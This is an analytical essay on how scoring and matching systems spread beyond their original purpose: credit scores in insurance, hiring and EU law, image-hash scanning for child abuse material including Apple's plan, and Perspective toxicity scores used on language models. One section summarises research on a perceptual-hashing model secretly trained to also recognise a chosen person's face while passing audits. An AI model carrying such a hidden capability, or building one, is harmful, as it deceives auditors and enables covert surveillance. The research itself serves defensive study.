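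The study did not establish why credit history predicts claims. One theory was that people with poor credit spend less on maintaining their cars. If so, the link should be much weaker for new cars, but the lowest scorers cost insurers 1.68 times as much as the highest on the newest cars and 1.81 times as much on the oldest. Consumer groups attacked the study for endorsing a link it could not explain. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), they argued that insurers could price by hair colour if they did not have to show a connection. But hair colour would be useful to an insurer only if it predicted claims, as credit history does.

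Rona-Tas makes a better objection, that claims are not the same as accidents. People with savings often pay for small repairs themselves to keep their premiums down, while poorer people have to claim. An insurance score may therefore partly measure poverty, and "assess a driver's risk" can refer to either the cost of claims or the danger on the road. The 1.7 ratio is some evidence against this explanation because it concerns damage to other people's property, where the other owner has good reason to claim. Still, a driver with savings could settle a minor collision privately.

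Wider use of credit scores can also do harm when the scores are accurate on average. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* argues that charging economically unstable people more for insurance makes them more unstable. Rona-Tas describes how this could lower their scores again, since money spent on a higher premium can't go towards a loan. He grants that the evidence for this feedback is much weaker than the evidence of errors in credit files.

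Errors in a credit file carry over when the file is used for other purposes. In a simplified form of Rona-Tas's notation, let X be a person's true history and m the mistakes in the file. A lender's score is then b(X + m) plus some prediction error, and an insurer's is b′(X + m) plus another. Fitting the formula to insurance claims changes the weights from b to b′ but does not change m, so one false default can raise the price of both a loan and car insurance, and perhaps lead a landlord to reject the person. Rona-Tas cites a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission in which 21 per cent of consumers found errors that led to a change in their file, and 5 per cent moved to a lower risk tier as a result. For a large lender or insurer, overcharging some customers and undercharging others roughly cancel out, but the overcharged customers still pay too much.

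### Hiring

Employers began using credit checks much more around 1988, when Congress banned lie-detector tests in hiring. At first, the theory was that people in financial trouble are more likely to steal. Employers later treated credit history as a sign of conscientiousness and integrity in general. By 2009, 60 per cent of the 433 firms in a survey that Rona-Tas cites checked job candidates' credit, and 13 per cent did so for every opening.

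The evidence that credit checks help employers choose better workers is mixed and rather thin. Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer found no relationship between employees' credit history and their performance ratings or misconduct, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*. Demos, which campaigns against credit checks, describes an earlier study by the same pair in *Discrediting Workers*. A large employer paid for that study, which used a small sample of 178 people in financial services and collections jobs, made up of 108 current employees and 70 who had been dismissed or had otherwise left. Because the sample included only people the employer had hired, a real relationship would be harder to detect if managers had already turned down the applicants with the worst credit.

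Andrew Weaver, an economist at the University of Illinois, concluded from a national survey of people who were aged 14 to 21 in 1979 that credit has little to do with productivity (Halbleib, *Study shows credit checks don't predict job performance*). *No Credit Where Credit Reports Are Due*, in strategy+business, describes what appears to be the same study. The researcher excluded people whose poor credit had relatively innocent causes, such as divorce or illness, and found that the wages of the others with poor credit grew no more slowly than those of people with good credit. Wages measure job performance only indirectly, but a large difference in performance would probably show up in a long wage record.

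One study, *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, gives employers some support. It combined FICO scores with personality tests and supervisors' ratings. People with higher scores tended to be more conscientious and less agreeable, and their scores were related to how well they did their tasks and to helpful behaviour beyond their duties. However, the scores did not predict misconduct at work, even though employers originally checked credit because of concerns about theft. Employers also don't receive FICO scores, so the study only indirectly supports a manager's reading of a credit report.

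### What happened when states banned credit checks

In 2007, Washington became the first state to restrict employers' use of credit reports, and by November 2018 eleven states had done so. Most of these states exempted jobs that involve money or sensitive information. Because the bans began at different times and covered only some jobs, economists could compare workers and vacancies subject to a ban with similar ones that were not.

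Friedberg and colleagues used a survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013. They looked at unemployed people who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses, a group likely to have poor credit reports. After a state banned employer credit checks, these people's rate of finding work rose by 28 per cent relative to similar people in states without a ban, which shortened an average spell of unemployment by about seven weeks. The improvement occurred only among people looking for jobs that the bans covered, and their new jobs lasted longer.

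In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2019) counted online job advertisements by county and occupation from 2005 to 2016. After a ban on employer credit checks, advertisements for the affected occupations fell by 5.5 per cent relative to exempt occupations in the same county and to the same occupations nationwide. The fall was larger in counties where many people had poor credit, and for jobs that did not require a college education. Cortés and colleagues infer that employers had been using credit reports as a signal, and that a degree could partly replace that signal.

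*"No More Credit Score" Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution* (2016) found that employers asked for more education and experience after a ban. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but the study suggests that, on balance, outcomes became relatively worse for people with middling to low scores, those under 22 and Black workers. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans cut the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points and raised the rate at which Black new hires involuntarily lost their jobs by 4 percentage points. Their explanation is that interviews and other ways of judging applicants are less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones, so employers made worse choices without the credit report.

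These findings can all be true, because a ban may help the people with the worst records and harm others whom employers then judge by cruder signs. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant effect on total employment and could not rule out small losses for people without money trouble.

Evidence from the bans is mixed on whether credit reports predict good work. The job losses in Bartik and Nelson's study suggest that the reports contained useful information, while the longer-lasting jobs in Friedberg and colleagues' study suggest that employers had been rejecting good workers. The bans do show that employers who lose one loose measure of reliability will look for another, which may be no better.

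### The American list of permissible purposes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is an early example of purpose-binding in law. A credit bureau may supply a report on someone "under the following circumstances and no other", in the words of the statute that TransUnion's *Permissible Purpose* reproduces. A notice from Experian to the companies that use its reports sets out the main ones:

- a court order or a federal grand jury subpoena
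- the consumer's own written instructions
- lending to the consumer, or reviewing or collecting on an account
- employment, including promotion, if the consumer has given written permission
- insurance for which the consumer has applied
- a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer initiates.

Most of these entries name a kind of decision, so the list restricts the use of reports more than a general licence to "assess risk" would. It does not allow a neighbour to obtain a report out of curiosity. The entry for employment has extra conditions, and the U.S. Code requires employers to certify to the bureau that they are following them.

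The last entry allows many of the uses that the others exclude, because it names no type of business or decision. A phone company can rely on it, and so can a landlord, since the tenant starts the transaction by applying for the flat. It does exclude anyone who has no dealings with the consumer. Like the entries for insurance and employment, it doesn't require the report to predict anything relevant to the transaction.

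Congress listed insurers and employers explicitly, but it made no decision about landlords. If the last entry had named particular transactions, landlords would have needed either their own entry or the applicant's written instructions. Those instructions would have been easy to get, because a person who needs somewhere to live will usually sign. A narrower list would therefore have required a new written decision, but it probably would not have stopped many checks.

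State legislatures have set more detailed rules. According to the Federal Trade Commission, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information by June 2006, and 27 of them had adopted a model law or a close variant. The model law bars insurers from refusing cover or raising a premium based on credit information alone. Hawaii banned the use of credit information for car insurance, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through their control of rates. The bans on employer credit checks are more detailed still, because legislators decided for which jobs employers may consider a credit report.

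### Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice

European law protects people by restricting automated decisions rather than by limiting who can buy scores. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that seriously affect them. Credit agencies could argue that they only calculated scores and that their customers made the decisions.

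The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, held that calculating the probability that someone will meet payment commitments is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the judges feared nobody would have to comply with Article 22 if the score counted as mere preparation. They sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed such scoring.

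The ruling applies to secondary uses as well as loans. It covers a company that draws strongly on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person, and that contract can be a lease or a job. It does not cover an employer who reads a credit file that contains no score, because the employer is not using a probability value. Nor does it cover a landlord who gives a score little weight, although an applicant will rarely be able to tell how much weight the score was given. A car insurer that uses a score only to set the premium is a harder case, because the ruling does not mention price.

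The other case arose from a secondary use, when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the agency had to describe to her the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The agency could, for instance, show how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

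The ruling gives people a way to find out that a score is poorly suited to its new purpose, but it does not require anyone to show beforehand that a score built for loans is a sensible basis for refusing a cheap phone contract.

### The AI Act and the new rules on consumer credit

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which carries extra duties. The entry covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It therefore applies to the system that produces a credit score, even when a landlord or phone company uses the score. The Act's preamble states that such scores affect access to housing, electricity and telephone services.

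A system that predicts something else directly from credit data, without first producing a credit score, may fall outside the EU AI Act's entry on creditworthiness. The Act lists recruitment separately, so that entry covers a tool that ranks job applicants by their finances. It also lists insurance, but only life and health insurance, so a score that predicts car insurance claims from credit history seems to fall under neither the creditworthiness entry nor the insurance one. The Act has no entry for private renting. A tenant score that estimates whether someone can afford the rent looks much like an assessment of creditworthiness, but one that predicts noise or damage does not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to help with such borderline cases by giving examples of systems that do and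 do not count as high-risk.

The exception for fraud raises a similar difficulty. A lender may use much the same data to check for a false identity as to estimate the risk of default, and either check can lead to a refusal. The exception depends on the purpose, so a lender would lose it if it started using fraud alerts to judge who could repay. An outsider would find that change hard to detect, because the software and the alerts could stay the same.

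The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, comes closer to a full use description. It specifies who makes the assessment (a lender), who is assessed (a consumer applying for credit), for which decision, and with what data. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use health data or information from social networks. If software carries out the assessment, the consumer can ask for a human to explain and review it. The directive covers only lending, not insurance premiums, hiring or ordinary leases. The Austrian customer could have relied on it only if her contract had included a handset bought on credit.

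## Image matching built to find child abuse material

Online services find known photographs of child sexual abuse by comparing users' pictures with a list from a child-protection organisation. The matching software is not specific to abuse material, because it works equally well on any pictures that somebody puts on the list.

### How perceptual hashing works

The usual technique is perceptual hashing. It reduces a picture to a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, recompresses or slightly edits the picture. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, describe the procedure:

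1. An organisation that may lawfully hold illegal images runs each one through a hashing algorithm and puts the hashes on a list.
2. The service receives only the hashes, because possessing the images is a crime in many countries.
3. When a user uploads or sends a picture, the same algorithm computes its hash.
4. The software measures the distance between this hash and each hash on the list. For hashes made of ones and zeros, the distance is usually the number of positions in which they differ.
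5. If any distance is below a set threshold, the software reports a match.

The software flags a picture X if f(H(X), dᵢ) < T for at least one i, where H(X) is the picture's hash, each dᵢ is a hash on the list, f is the distance and T is the threshold.

Suppose that hashes have 256 digits and the threshold is 20 (an invented figure). A resized copy whose hash differs from the original's in six digits would match. An unrelated photograph would not, because its hash would differ in about half the digits. A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures. A longer list also produces more false matches, as a larger gallery does in face matching.

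### The list sets the purpose

No step in this procedure checks whether a picture is illegal. The requirement is to detect known illegal images, but the software detects copies of whatever is on the supplied list, which is the reference data in a use description. In Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, the engineer Eric Rescorla writes that to such a system "they're just images". For example, he writes, whoever controls the list could add a digital artwork and find everyone who had made a copy.

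The best-known system of this kind is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, from 2009. Services run such software on their own servers, matching images against lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. US providers must report what they find to NCMEC's clearinghouse. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in 2020, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

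Hardly anyone disputes that child abuse images are illegal, so "illegal" and "on the list" mean nearly the same thing as long as the organisations list only those images. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do, because looking through the source images could itself be a crime.

### The shared database of terrorist content

People disagree much more about what counts as a terrorist image than about what counts as child abuse material, but the same technique is used to match both. Facebook released a hashing algorithm called PDQ for both kinds of image in 2019, according to a news report that Abelson and colleagues cite.

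Around 2016, several large technology companies set up a shared database of hashes so that when one found terrorist material, the others could find copies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs it. To find common ground, the companies at first limited the database to material from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021). Nearly all the hashes concerned groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. Three manifestos popular with white supremacists did not qualify, although GIFCT said they were widely recognised as terrorist propaganda.

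GNET (2021), a research network on extremism and technology, argued that relying on the UN list could bias the database even if the list itself was fair. The UN adds a group only after acts serious enough to bring international sanctions, so the database could miss violent extremists who met some other reasonable definition.

GIFCT widened the rules after a consultation it announced in February 2021 (GIFCT, 2021). Under its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), companies may also share hashes of attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications, and material that an attacker or accomplice made, if the attack triggered GIFCT's emergency procedure. A later review recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised changes throughout 2025.

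The early complaint about GIFCT's hash database was that it covered too little, the opposite of function creep. GIFCT then extended it openly, with published criteria that anyone can read and dispute. However, outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular hash qualifies. GIFCT wrote the criteria for its own members and didn't need approval from anyone outside the industry to make the change.

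### Apple's plan for phones

A service can match pictures on its servers only if it can read them. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and the recipient can read the message. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by matching pictures on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

In August 2021 Apple proposed a version of this for photographs stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would hash each photograph during upload, compare it with an encrypted copy of the list and attach an encrypted record of the result. Apple's servers could open the records of matching photographs only once an account had about 30 matches. Staff would then look at low-resolution copies and, if they confirmed abuse, close the account and notify NCMEC.

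Apple (2021) published its safeguards in a security review:

- A hash would go on the list only if at least two child-protection organisations, in countries with different governments, had each supplied it.
- Apple would report nobody until a person had looked at the matching pictures.
- Phones worldwide would carry the same list as part of the operating system. Apple would publish a code with which users could check their copy, and outside auditors could confirm how Apple had put the list together.
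- The software would scan only photographs on their way to iCloud.

Apple also tested the system for accidental matches and found three among 100 million ordinary photographs. It cautiously assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold of 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photographs would contain one false match on average. Thirty would be extremely unlikely unless the errors clustered, for instance across many nearly identical shots.

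The threshold protects people from accidental matches, but not from changes to the list of images the system searches for. Apple acknowledged that it could not inspect the source images and that an organisation might add other pictures by mistake or under coercion. Keeping the system to its purpose therefore depended mostly on the two-country rule and the human check.

### The objections and Apple's withdrawal

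In October 2021, Abelson and 13 other security researchers replied that client-side scanning was bulk surveillance because it would search everyone's device without a warrant or any suspicion. They praised Apple for publishing its design but did not think any design could make such scanning safe. They thought "only policy decisions" would prevent governments from extending it to other material.

They described how someone could defeat an inspection of the list by altering a genuine abuse image so that its hash also matched a different picture, such as a protest photograph. The inspector would see only abuse images. Under Apple's plan, the staff checking matches would still see the protest photograph and could reject it, unless a government had ordered them to pass it on. The two-country rule would make such an order harder to carry out, although two allied governments might cooperate.

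Abelson and colleagues also thought that NCMEC might come under pressure to add face recognition, since it also looks for missing children. Their strongest precedent is Green Dam, a program that China required on all new personal computers from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but the program also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam shows that a government can hide a political search inside a filter, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a country with independent courts and a company willing to refuse.

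The researchers wanted any scanning system to have built-in limits on what material it could scan, which parts of the device it could reach, and who could set the targets and receive the alerts. These limits are close to a use description, but the researchers also wanted the technology to enforce them.

Apple delayed the launch after researchers published attacks on its hashing algorithm, and dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In August 2023, Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked Apple to revive the plan. She wrote that the plan had promised to remove millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud, and that finding them respects the privacy of the survivors they show.

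In its reply, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Apple had answered that question in its 2021 review by citing the two-country rule and the published code, and it didn't explain in the reply why those were no longer enough. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple over alleged abuse material on iCloud and left it to lawmakers to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

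### A hashing model with a hidden second task

Supporters of client-side scanning argue that it carries little risk because it can only find copies of known illegal images. Jain and colleagues tested this claim by trying to build a hashing model that performed its stated task well and also recognised one chosen person's face. Modern hashing algorithms are large machine-learning models, which can learn a second task alongside the first.

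The researchers imagined an attacker who supplies the hashing algorithm to messaging services, can add a picture to the list and can see whatever the system flags. They trained ten ordinary models to find copied images, and ten more that were each also trained to give similar hashes to photographs of a particular person. They tested all twenty on copied images and on photographs of those people that were not in the training data.

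The two sets of models did equally well at finding copies. But the altered models flagged about two thirds of the new photographs of their target, on average, while the ordinary models flagged about 1 per cent. Results varied a lot between targets. A single model trained to recognise all ten people still flagged about half of their photographs.

Adding one picture to the list was enough to switch on the face search. The researchers showed that they could disguise this picture as an ordinary entry. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images for the demonstration.

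An auditor would have had little reason to suspect the altered models. They did not react to faces in general, could not recognise anyone other than the target, and falsely flagged ordinary pictures about as often as the unaltered models did. An auditor with photographs of the target could have exposed the second task, but would have needed to know whom to look for.

A test of the stated capability therefore cannot show that a system does nothing else. A reviewer who approved "detect copies of known images" based on these results would have approved both sets of models, and testing more copied images would not have helped. Examining how the provider trained the model, or having someone independent train it, would help more.

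The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried one out. The attacker would also need to control several parts of the system. Apple planned to write the algorithm and check the matches itself, using a list supplied by organisations in two countries, so no single outside body would have had all the powers the experiment assumed. Jain and colleagues think that older, simpler algorithms such as PDQ would be harder to subvert, though they are worse at finding copies.

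### The EU's temporary permission

EU law limits the purpose of scanning more precisely than Apple's software could have. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Providers that had been voluntarily scanning for child abuse material then needed an exception, so the EU passed a temporary one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

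Talks on a further extension failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), and the exception lapsed. In July the EU adopted a new one, Regulation 2026/1881, which allows scanning until 3 April 2028.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets providers scan messages for the "sole purpose" of finding, reporting and removing child sexual abuse material and detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual abuse. The regulation excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the messages are about. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before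 the provider reports it.

The regulation also restricts what happens after a match. Providers may keep the data for at most 12 months, and may answer police requests for it only in connection with child sexual abuse offences. This exception would not cover a request for the same data in a drugs case.

According to the regulation's preamble, the hash lists come from organisations that work against child sexual abuse and contain verified material. A provider that added protest photographs would break the sole-purpose rule, but the rule could be enforced only if someone noticed the addition. Providers must publish yearly figures on the cases they find, users' complaints and error rates. These figures might reveal a badly corrupted list, but probably not a single added picture.

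This is the fullest use description in any of the cases so far, and the bodies that wrote it do not do the scanning. The Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law to add terrorism. They must also decide whether to renew the current law when it expires, even if nobody proposes a new use, and the lapse in April showed that renewal is not automatic.

### The case for scanning, and the fear of extension

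Police and child-protection groups say that scanning finds victims nobody would otherwise find. According to the regulation, it has helped to identify and rescue children, investigate offenders and stop old images from circulating. In March, a week before the exception lapsed, Europol's director expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The IWF describes matching known images as effective, already in use and protective of privacy.

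Some evidence suggests that officials are interested in scanning for other crimes. Abelson and colleagues cite a November 2020 Council resolution on encryption that, by their account, covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. They also report that Europol searches text for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Neither is a request to add those crimes to the child-protection law. The 2026 dispute is reportedly about how much scanning for child abuse to allow.

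Supporters answer the fear that the software will be extended to other uses by saying that it only finds known illegal images. That is reasonable if a rule limits the software to this sole purpose and the list of images is trustworthy. The argument doesn't hold for new images or grooming, because there is no list of those. To detect them, providers need software that learns from examples, and what it has learned is harder to inspect than entries on a list. The regulation requires a person to confirm these cases, which reduces the risk of false reports but doesn't reveal what else the software might have learned to detect.

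### The permanent law

The permanent law that the European Commission proposed in May 2022 would originally have extended scanning to encrypted messages. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission have provisionally agreed to exclude those messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary of official and leaked documents. The table compares the interim rules with the main positions on unencrypted messages described in that summary.

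| Condition | Interim regulation | Widest scope, backed by at least nine member states | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Any user's | Any user's | Specific users' |
| What to look for | Known and new abuse images, grooming | Known and new abuse images, grooming | Known abuse images only |
| Who decides | The provider | The provider | The provider, with advance approval |

Several other member states want to include new images but not grooming, and some want known images only. France and Hungary have called grooming a red line. Spain's representative argued for scanning, citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish campaigners had found on TikTok.

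In June, EU states and Parliament were already divided over whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan users under suspicion (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks in late September brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

Parliament's version would require a new decision for each target, as a wiretap does, so it would leave less room for unexamined uses than either alternative. It would also miss people whom nobody yet suspects, and finding them is much of the reason for scanning everyone. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, counters that the Commission's own assessment is unclear on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

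The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, providers can keep scanning under the interim rules until April 2028.

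## Toxicity scores used beyond comment moderation

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores how likely people are to find a piece of text toxic. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help moderators of online comments. AI developers later used the scores to filter training data for language models and to evaluate the models' output. Unlike the scanning of private messages in Europe, these new uses required no new law or regulator's permission. The main restraint on them was Jigsaw's documentation of the scores' intended uses.

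### From raters' opinions to a score

According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), Jigsaw's staff began the project after meeting women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. They saw abuse as something that silences people. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* reflects this view in defining a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the discussion.

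A copy of Jigsaw's documentation kept by ModsysML, a software project, describes how these opinions become a number:

1. Between three and ten crowdworkers read a comment, and each marks whether it is toxic.
2. Jigsaw converts the marks into a fraction. If six of ten raters call the comment toxic, its label is 0.6.
3. Jigsaw trains a model on millions of labelled comments from Wikipedia, The New York Times and other sites.
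4. The model gives any new text a score between 0 and 1.

A score of 0.8 is an estimate that about eight in ten raters would call the text toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that the model is more certain such a text is toxic than one scoring 0.5, but the text is not necessarily worse. A mild insult that everyone recognises could therefore outscore a veiled threat.

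The model receives only the text, not who is speaking to whom, so a slur gets the same score from a bully as from someone reclaiming the word. The score can also be plainly wrong. In a slide presentation, Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave a polite sentence a score of 32 per cent when it began "As a Black woman" and 3 per cent when it began "As a French man".

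Researchers disagree about whether the score is a true probability. Welbl and colleagues treat it as one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary text. If a score of 0.8 is right for that set, and only 5 per cent of the comments on some website are toxic, the chance that a comment with this score is toxic there is

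0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The sum assumes that toxic comments look alike in both places, which they may not. Still, it shows why a threshold that suits one collection of text may not suit another.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that the raters' instructions were broader than the public definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but raters could mark a comment as toxic for either reason.

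### The model card

Jigsaw's advice on suitable uses appeared in a model card, a document of a page or two that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the format. A card states the uses that the developer had in mind and those that are out of scope, an idea they took partly from warning labels on food and toys. It also reports how well the model works for different groups of people. One of their two examples was a card for Perspective's toxicity model, which gives three pieces of guidance:

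- The model is for "a wide range of use cases", such as supporting human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments.
- It is not for fully automated moderation.
- It is not for judging specific individuals.

The card does not mention language models. The table compares the use that Jigsaw started with and the two that followed.

| Condition | Comment moderation | Filtering training data | Grading a language model |
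|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the system | A publisher or online forum | An AI developer | An AI developer or researcher |
| On whom | A person who has posted a comment | Everyone whose writing is in the collection | Nobody directly, since a model wrote the text |
| Input data | A comment | Web pages and other documents | Short passages written by the model |
| Decision | Publish the comment or send it to a moderator | Keep the document or drop it | How toxic the model is, and how it ranks against others |

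Filtering resembles the fully automated moderation that Jigsaw advised against, because software discards documents that no human has checked. But filtering leaves the writer's words online, and a filter's mistake harms the writer less directly than a moderator's does. The phrase "a wide range of use cases" leaves almost every condition open, and a developer could reasonably conclude that the card allowed filtering. The card also contains no argument against grading a model.

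The card also did not bind anyone, unlike a usage policy, which binds customers who accept it. However, Jigsaw required people to apply for access, on criteria that Hartmann and colleagues call opaque, so it could have refused developers whose plans it disliked.

### How language models came into it

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) made the scores a standard way to grade language models. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half, had models complete each first half 25 times, and scored the completions with Perspective. For about half of the harmless openings, GPT-3 produced at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more.

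The researchers chose an automated measure because there was too much text for people to read. One part of the project alone involved scoring at least 80 gigabytes. They checked the scores against their own judgement on two small samples. Agreement was 88 per cent for 100 documents from the web and 80 per cent for 100 passages written by GPT-2. Perspective was somewhat less reliable on the generated text, though still useful.

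Google researchers used the method in *GLaM* (2021), a paper on one of the company's language models. By June 2023 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had also used Perspective, according to Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw and had helped write the model card. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Vasserman welcomed this as a "new use case" for a tool Jigsaw had created for another purpose, but warned that developers who filtered too much could leave a model unable to talk about some identities.

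Hartmann and colleagues later sorted 223 research papers by how they used Perspective. Researchers tested it or compared it with other systems in 83 papers. They used it to grade or probe language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29.

### What the filters removed

Several teams tested how filtering by toxicity score affected language models. Their models were tiny by today's standards, so the figures are outdated, but they are still the best evidence of what happened when developers used the scores for a new purpose.

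Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, after removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the collection, respectively. With the strictest filter, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 25 fell from 44 to 17 per cent, and human raters also found less toxicity.

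Filtering made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by its loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that came next. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so these increases multiply it by about 1.2 and 2.5.

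A filter against toxic text should make a model worse at predicting such text. Welbl and colleagues found that it also raised the model's loss more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than about actors, more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English (the researchers' term for the comparison dialect).

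The scores also became less reliable as the models improved. After strong filtering, human raters disagreed with most of the scores above 0.75. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the strictest model's completions that scored above 0.5. Lowering the scores further might therefore have removed more harmless text about gay people without making the model less offensive.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with four other ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. In crowdworkers' comparisons with the original GPT-2, the altered models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

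Xu and colleagues altered the models using a public set of comments that Jigsaw had released with raters' labels. They did not use Perspective's scores, so their results concern the labels rather than the service. They blame two faults in such data: raters unfamiliar with African-American English mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the groups they attack. A model can then learn to associate the dialect or the group's name with toxicity.

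In the documentation that ModsysML copied, Jigsaw advised researchers who filter data to remove only text scoring above 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. Welbl and colleagues filtered far more strictly. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried a wider range of thresholds in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which reports that the documentation suggested anything from 0.3 to 0.9. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same web collection and tested how well each model answered questions.

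| Remove text scoring above | Share of text kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavier filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, a drawback for anyone building a moderation tool. Longpre and colleagues note that some of the decline in question answering may come from having less training text. Question answering did not decline at the 0.95 threshold. A developer who followed Jigsaw's stricter advice would probably have avoided most of the damage, although question answering is a poor test of whether a model can still handle a minority dialect.

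### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained its model from time to time because slurs and coded insults change, and because early versions had treated words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as signs of toxicity. Mitchell and colleagues showed in their model card that version 5 handled these words much better than version 1, and recommended a new card for every release. Such updates help moderators, but they also change the measure that researchers use to compare this year's language model with last year's.

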